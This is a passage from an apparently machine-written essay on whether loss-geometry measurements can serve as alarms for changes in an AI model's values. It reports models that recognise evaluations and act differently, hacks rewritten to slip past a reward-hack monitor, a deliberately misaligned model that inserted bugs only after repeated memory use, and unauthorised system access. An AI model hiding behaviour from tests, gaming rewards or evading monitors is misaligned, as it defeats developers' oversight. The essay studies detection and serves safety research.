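The input with loss b² is the kind the developers should add, because its loss depends only on b, the weight that the ordinary data ignore. Yet its susceptibility is the same as that of an input whose loss is always 0. The ordinary loss doesn't vary with b, so it has no covariance with anything that depends only on b. A different choice of φ could fix this, but the developers would first have to know that b was worth watching.

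The variance is more helpful. It is four million times as large in the second row as in the first, because nothing in the ordinary data stops the sampler from moving b. A high variance means that weights that perform almost equally well on the measured data perform very differently on the new input.

In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) already compute this quantity, which is how the losses on different inputs vary together during the same kind of sampling, to map which inputs a network treats alike. In a small transformer they trained on addition and division, with a separate vocabulary for each, the losses on addition problems had almost no covariance with those on division problems. A measurement on addition alone would therefore probably provide little information about a change in how the model divides.

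Nobody appears to have tested whether developers can use the variance to find gaps in measurement data. The settings greatly affect the results, as the last column of the table shows. With the settings that Urdshals and colleagues used, the variance for b² is only 1.4 times that for a², because the pull towards the checkpoint restrains both weights. Meaningless text might also have a high variance, so developers would still need to judge which inputs matter. The method can also rank only inputs that someone has already thought of.

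### Situations nobody lists

Developers can extend a list of situations by combining their features. They might list 30 yes-or-no features, such as whether an unapproved supplier is cheapest, whether the order is urgent and whether a person will review it. They could then generate inputs in which each feature is present half the time, independently of the others.

Thirty features allow about a billion combinations, too many to include in a dataset. But any given combination of six features appears in one input in 64 (1.6%). Under the earlier assumptions, a change that affects only those inputs would move the estimate by about three standard deviations. A single dataset could therefore give reasonable weight to every combination of up to six listed features. A combination of ten features appears in only 0.1% of inputs, and a change limited to those would move the estimate by 0.2 standard deviations.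 The shares would be much smaller in natural data. If each feature appeared in 1% of inputs, a combination of two would appear in one in 10,000.

A list of features to test doesn't help with a feature that nobody thinks to include. For example, a model might behave differently only when it learns that its developer is about to replace it, or only when two other models agree to cooperate with it, and the developer might think of one of these conditions but not the other. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that some misalignment might appear only in certain contexts and be harder to find, and more harmful, than the company expects.

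### Models that recognise tests

A model may also detect differences between data written for a measurement and real use. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* warns that a model may appear more cooperative or honest in a test than it would be after release, particularly if it infers that it has to look safe to be released.

Recent models often suspect that they are being tested. The UK government's AI Security Institute warns in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of the institute's pre-release tests, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

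A model can consider whether it is being tested without behaving differently as a result. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic also looked for signs inside the model that such awareness had influenced a concrete choice, and found them in 43% of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2 and 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema argues that the company says little about how large the effect was or whether it made the model behave better or worse.

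Geometric measurements can also miss changes in how a model behaves outside tests. Suppose a model outputs s·t + (1 − s)·r, where t is its answer for tests, r is its answer for real use, and s is the probability it assigns to the input being a test. If s is exactly 1 on every measured input, and stays at 1 when the weights change slightly, the weights behind r don't affect the measurement. Training could then change r completely without changing λ. If s is 0.99, those weights do affect it, but with a squared-error loss the curvature along them is only a ten-thousandth of what it would be at s = 0.

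Measuring geometry may have one advantage over an ordinary test, because the sampler also visits weights near the model's own. If small changes to the weights can stop the model from recognising a test, r may influence the output at some of the weights the sampler visits. This could partly explain why adding noise has worked on models that deliberately do badly on tests, although it was unreliable on models trained to do so.

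Developers could also run the measurement on records of real use. Past conversations are realistic, and the model doesn't have to take any real actions because the sampler computes losses on fixed text. But these records rarely include correct answers, so developers would have to write some or use the checkpoint's own outputs. They also contain only situations that have already occurred, and the most worrying situations may be ones no model has faced yet.

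Even with an ideal set of inputs, any practical measurement would miss some hidden behaviours. Cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that someone can build certain kinds of model with a hidden behaviour that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights.

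## How much reassurance a silent alarm gives

If a geometric alarm stays silent throughout a stretch of training, how much this should reassure developers depends on two rates. The alarm's sensitivity is the share of value-relevant changes that it flags. Its false-alarm rate is the share of stretches without such a change that it flags anyway, because of noise or because the model learned something harmless.

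Bayes' rule combines an alarm's sensitivity and false-alarm rate with the prior chance of a change in values to give the chance that a change occurred even though the alarm stayed silent. For example, if 100 of 1,000 stretches of training contain a change, an alarm with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 10% stays silent in 10 of those 100 stretches and in 810 of the other 900. So 10 of the 820 silent stretches, or about 1.2%, contain a change.

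| Sensitivity | Chance of a change after silence | Chance of a change after an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 50% | 5.8% | 36% |
| 10% | 10% | 10% |

The last row applies to exact misses, where a change in values leaves the measured landscape the same. The alarm then goes off only as often as it would have without the change. Its sensitivity equals its false-alarm rate, so silence is no evidence about whether such a change happened.

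The 10% starting chance is an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure. Whatever the starting chance, a silent alarm multiplies the odds of a change by (1 − sensitivity)/(1 − false-alarm rate). With the rates in the first row, this divides the odds by nine, so a 1% chance falls to about 0.1% and a 50% chance falls to 10%.

### Known cases are easier to see

Measuring an alarm's sensitivity requires a set of known changes, and a small set leaves a lot of uncertainty. If an alarm flags nine out of ten known changes, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 56% to nearly 100%.

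A larger set of known cases would still be biased, because people only learn of a change in a model's values if it affected some behaviour they tested or if they planted it themselves. The set leaves out any change that nobody planted and that didn't affect a tested behaviour.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), on the risks of its model Claude Mythos Preview, shows how much the choice of cases can matter. Its figures are for AI monitors that read what a model writes and does, not for measures of geometry. In one test, a monitor designed to detect reward hacks, which earn a high score in training without doing the task as intended, caught about 90% of the known hacks. Some that it missed look much like ordinary work, such as completing only the part of a task that affects the grade. Anthropic then took hacks that the monitor reliably caught and let the model rewrite them up to 50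 times, with access to the monitor's reasoning. About 40% of these hacks fell below the threshold for a severe issue, though Anthropic considers this test unrealistically hard.

Another monitor checks how people and models use Mythos Preview inside the company. The current version flagged every transcript in a set of artificial examples of dangerous behaviour, but almost none of the attacks that used the best strategy devised by a staff member of METR, an independent evaluation group. Its measured sensitivity therefore depended heavily on the test cases.

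Anthropic has also tested its alignment audits on models it had deliberately misaligned. The audits succeeded in the first three exercises and failed in the fourth. The fourth model introduced bugs into code, but only after people had used it several times with the same memory file. Anthropic's explanation is that its audits may miss behaviour that rarely or never occurs on the inputs they cover.

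Suppose that half of all value-relevant changes are visible to a geometric alarm, and that it flags 90% of those and 10% of the rest by chance. If every known case is visible, researchers will measure a sensitivity of 90% and conclude that silence lowers the chance of a change from 10% to 1.2%. The true sensitivity is 50%, so silence lowers the chance only to 5.8%. If only a tenth of changes are visible, the chance after silence is 9.2%.

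The changes in values that survive training may be disproportionately ones that the alarm misses. Further training tends to reverse a change that raises the training loss, and developers may notice the improvement if a change lowers it. A change that leaves the loss the same can persist without being reversed or noticed in this way, and an alarm that uses similar data may miss it too. Anthropic similarly argues that because training penalises misaligned actions that graders can see, a misaligned tendency that came up often in training and survived is more likely to be covert.

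A silent alarm gives less reassurance if developers changed the training process until it went silent. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* raises this concern about behavioural tests. If developers run the same tests on many checkpoints and use the results to steer training, the released model will pass most of them by construction, so passing is weaker evidence that the model is aligned.

A silent alarm can give much less reassurance if developers retrain every flagged model until the alarm stops. In the example of 1,000 stretches of training, the alarm flags 90 of the 100 changes. Suppose that retraining removes half of these 90 changes and hides the other 45 from the alarm. With the 10 that the alarm missed at first, 55 changes remain. All 1,000 stretches now end without an alarm, and 5.5% of them contain a change, compared with 1.2% of the silent stretches before retraining.

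To limit this effect, Anthropic doesn't train directly against its monitors or audits. When one of them reveals a problem, the company builds a separate test for developing a fix. It still acts on what the monitors and audits find, so they influence training indirectly. Developers could treat geometric measurements the same way.

### Changes in values that come with other changes

A new goal might come with a new skill or a new way of representing the world, which the alarm could detect even if geometry doesn't register values directly. This would fit the assumption, described in Shallow Review's *Learning dynamics and developmental interpretability*, that structures leave identifiable traces as they form.

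Some evidence supports this. In one of the toy models, a new concern for bystanders raised λ even though no measured output changed, and λ often changed on corner levels when the mouse started to seek the cheese. Anthropic also reports that small modifications to its usual training process haven't readily produced coherent or subtle misalignment. If accidental changes in values tend to be broad and clumsy, they probably affect many weights and inputs. But Anthropic judged misalignment by the models' behaviour, and it warns that the models in that study were much less capable than Mythos Preview.

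If the reply is right about most changes, a silent alarm gives more reassurance. With 80% of changes visible instead of half, the alarm's sensitivity is 74%, and silence lowers the chance of a value change from 10% to 3.1%.

However, skills also change when values don't. Suppose the alarm responds to new skills so readily that it goes off in 60% of the stretches without a change in values and 90% of those with one. Silence then lowers the chance of a change in values from 10% to 2.7%, which is still useful, but the alarm is silent in only 37% of stretches. In the other 63%, the chance rises only to 14%. The reply also doesn't help with a change that only redirects existing machinery.

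### What each use requires

Misses matter least if developers use the alarm to choose which checkpoints to inspect. Suppose a model's values changed just before one of 100 checkpoints, and the developers have time to examine ten closely. Ten checkpoints picked at random would include the right one 10% of the time. An alarm that detects half of all changes and falsely flags 10% of the other checkpoints would also select about ten, but these would include the right one 50% of the time.

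Developers can also use the alarm to trigger a closer look, in addition to their routine tests. Suppose the routine tests catch 60% of changes, the alarm flags half of the rest, and a closer look confirms every change the alarm flags. Together, the tests and the alarm catch 80% of changes. When the alarm misses a change, the developers are no worse off than they would be without it.

An alarm can make a model less safe if the developers skip the routine tests whenever it is silent. Suppose the alarm flags half of all changes in the model's values, and the tests catch 60% of changes whether or not they were flagged. Developers who test only when the alarm goes off would catch 30% of the changes, compared with 60% if they had no alarm and always ran the tests.

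The most demanding use of a silent alarm is to support a claim that nothing important changed. Developers might want to make this claim in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. If the measurements miss an important change, the claim is false, and nobody goes on to look for the mistake.

With a false-alarm rate of 10%, the alarm would need a sensitivity of about 92% for its silence to lower the probability of a change from 10% to 1%, and about 99.2% to lower it to 0.1%. To be 95% confident of the lower sensitivity, researchers would have to test the alarm on about 35 known changes, and it would have to detect all of them. For the higher sensitivity, they would need about 370, again with no misses. Even then, the result would apply only to changes like the ones they tested.

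The premise about sensitivity is easy to overlook in arguments of this kind. *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, a summary of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report, notes that many of the company's claims treat a lack of evidence for misalignment as evidence that there is none. Those claims depend on another claim, that models are unlikely to be able to hide misaligned reasoning and actions from the company's oversight. If that claim were wrong, finding nothing would be much less reassuring. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment from "very low" to "low" after the company disclosed incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations.

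Anthropic's search for those incidents also shows how to make a silent alarm more reassuring. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three cases in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The scan had left out some transcripts it should have included, and these contained a fourth case. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, using an initial filter to select 9.2 million for an AI model to review. This search found the four known cases again and no others of similar or worse severity.

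The wider search found the four known cases, so its failure to find others is some evidence that there were none. But all four happened in evaluations built by the same partner, so finding them is weaker evidence that the search would catch incidents of a different kind. For the same reason, a test of a geometric alarm on planted changes would be more convincing if it used several quite different kinds of change.

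### Adding a second instrument

Developers can supplement geometry with other methods. Behavioural tests can show that a model has started to favour harmful options even when the landscape's geometry hasn't changed. Activation probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal signals, may detect something like an intention to deceive before it affects an answer, if researchers know what signal to look for. Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to an output. EleutherAI turned to it after disappointing results with local volume, arguing that people can read the training data, whereas a network's weights are "inherently meaningless and uninterpretable".

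A second detector adds less the more often it fails in the same cases as the first. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, give the example of ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in 10 billion times if the failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the ten add nothing. Dung and Mai apply this to methods of training safe models, but the arithmetic is the same for detectors.

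Detectors can fail together because they share data. Suppose a geometric alarm and an activation probe use the same inputs, and half of all value-relevant changes don't affect how the model handles those inputs. As before, each instrument flags 90% of the visible changes and otherwise goes off by chance 10% of the time, so each has an overall sensitivity of 50%. Suppose also that their errors are independent once we know whether a change is visible.

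| Instruments, all silent | Chance of a change |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| The alarm alone | 5.8% |
| Both, if their misses were fully independent | 3.3% |
| Both, with the same data | 5.3% |
| Both, where each can see exactly the changes the other can't | 1.2% |

The probe lowers the chance that the model's values have changed from 5.8% to only 5.3%. If the misses were fully independent, the chance would fall to 3.3%. Adding more instruments that use the same data would never bring it below about 5.3%, because almost all the remaining risk comes from changes that none of them can detect. A probe that was no more sensitive but used complementary data would lower the chance to 1.2%.

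Shared data are common because reusing transcripts saves work. Anthropic, as cheema describes, scored Claude Mythos 5.2's internal signals on the transcripts from the model's automated behavioural audit. These scores can reveal motives that the model's answers don't show, but neither they nor the audit can detect a disposition that the audit's scenarios never bring out.

Checks that use different data can catch what an audit misses. The audit missed the model that misbehaved only after repeated use of a memory file, but Anthropic reports that its monitoring of use detected the harmful behaviour and its training monitors detected the data that had taught it. Inspecting training data can still miss problems because, as Anthropic notes, a model can pick up a bad tendency from an unbalanced collection of examples that each look harmless.

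Dung and Mai conclude that research should often favour a method that fails in different cases from existing methods over one that fails less often but in the same cases. By that standard, geometric measurements could be worth adding even if their sensitivity is modest, but only if they detect changes that behavioural tests miss. Using the same prompts for both would make that less likely.

### What developers report using

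No developer or outside evaluator appears to have publicly reported using loss geometry in a release decision or a safety case. Anthropic has published some of the most detailed accounts of its evidence. To judge whether Mythos Preview was aligned, it used an alignment audit, internal trial use, checks of training data and training tasks, experience with earlier models, and tests of the model's ability to act covertly. It also mentions limited work on the internal signals of recent models. In August 2026, Anthropic argued that severe, pervasive misalignment was very unlikely in its newer models, based on its experience with earlier models and with deliberately misaligned ones, its training process, and its alignment assessment.

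Developers might use geometric measurements privately, since they don't publish everything about how they train and test models. But the researchers who developed the approach don't claim to have influenced developers in this way. At the end of 2024, Timaeus reported that it had extended its main techniques to models with billions of weights, which removed its main concerns about their practicality. It aimed to affect the safety of leading models in 2025. In June 2026, Hoogland, Murfet and others from Timaeus joined researchers from the UK's AI Security Institute to found a larger nonprofit, Resolution. They wrote in their launch announcement that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the leading models.

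Resolution's founders think this will take more engineering than small nonprofits can easily manage. They also expect singular learning theory to provide only part of what developers need, since it might show when to intervene in training but not what behaviour to aim for. An alarm could help developers decide when to intervene even if it missed many changes, but nobody has yet measured its sensitivity well enough for its silence to count as evidence that a model's values stayed the same.
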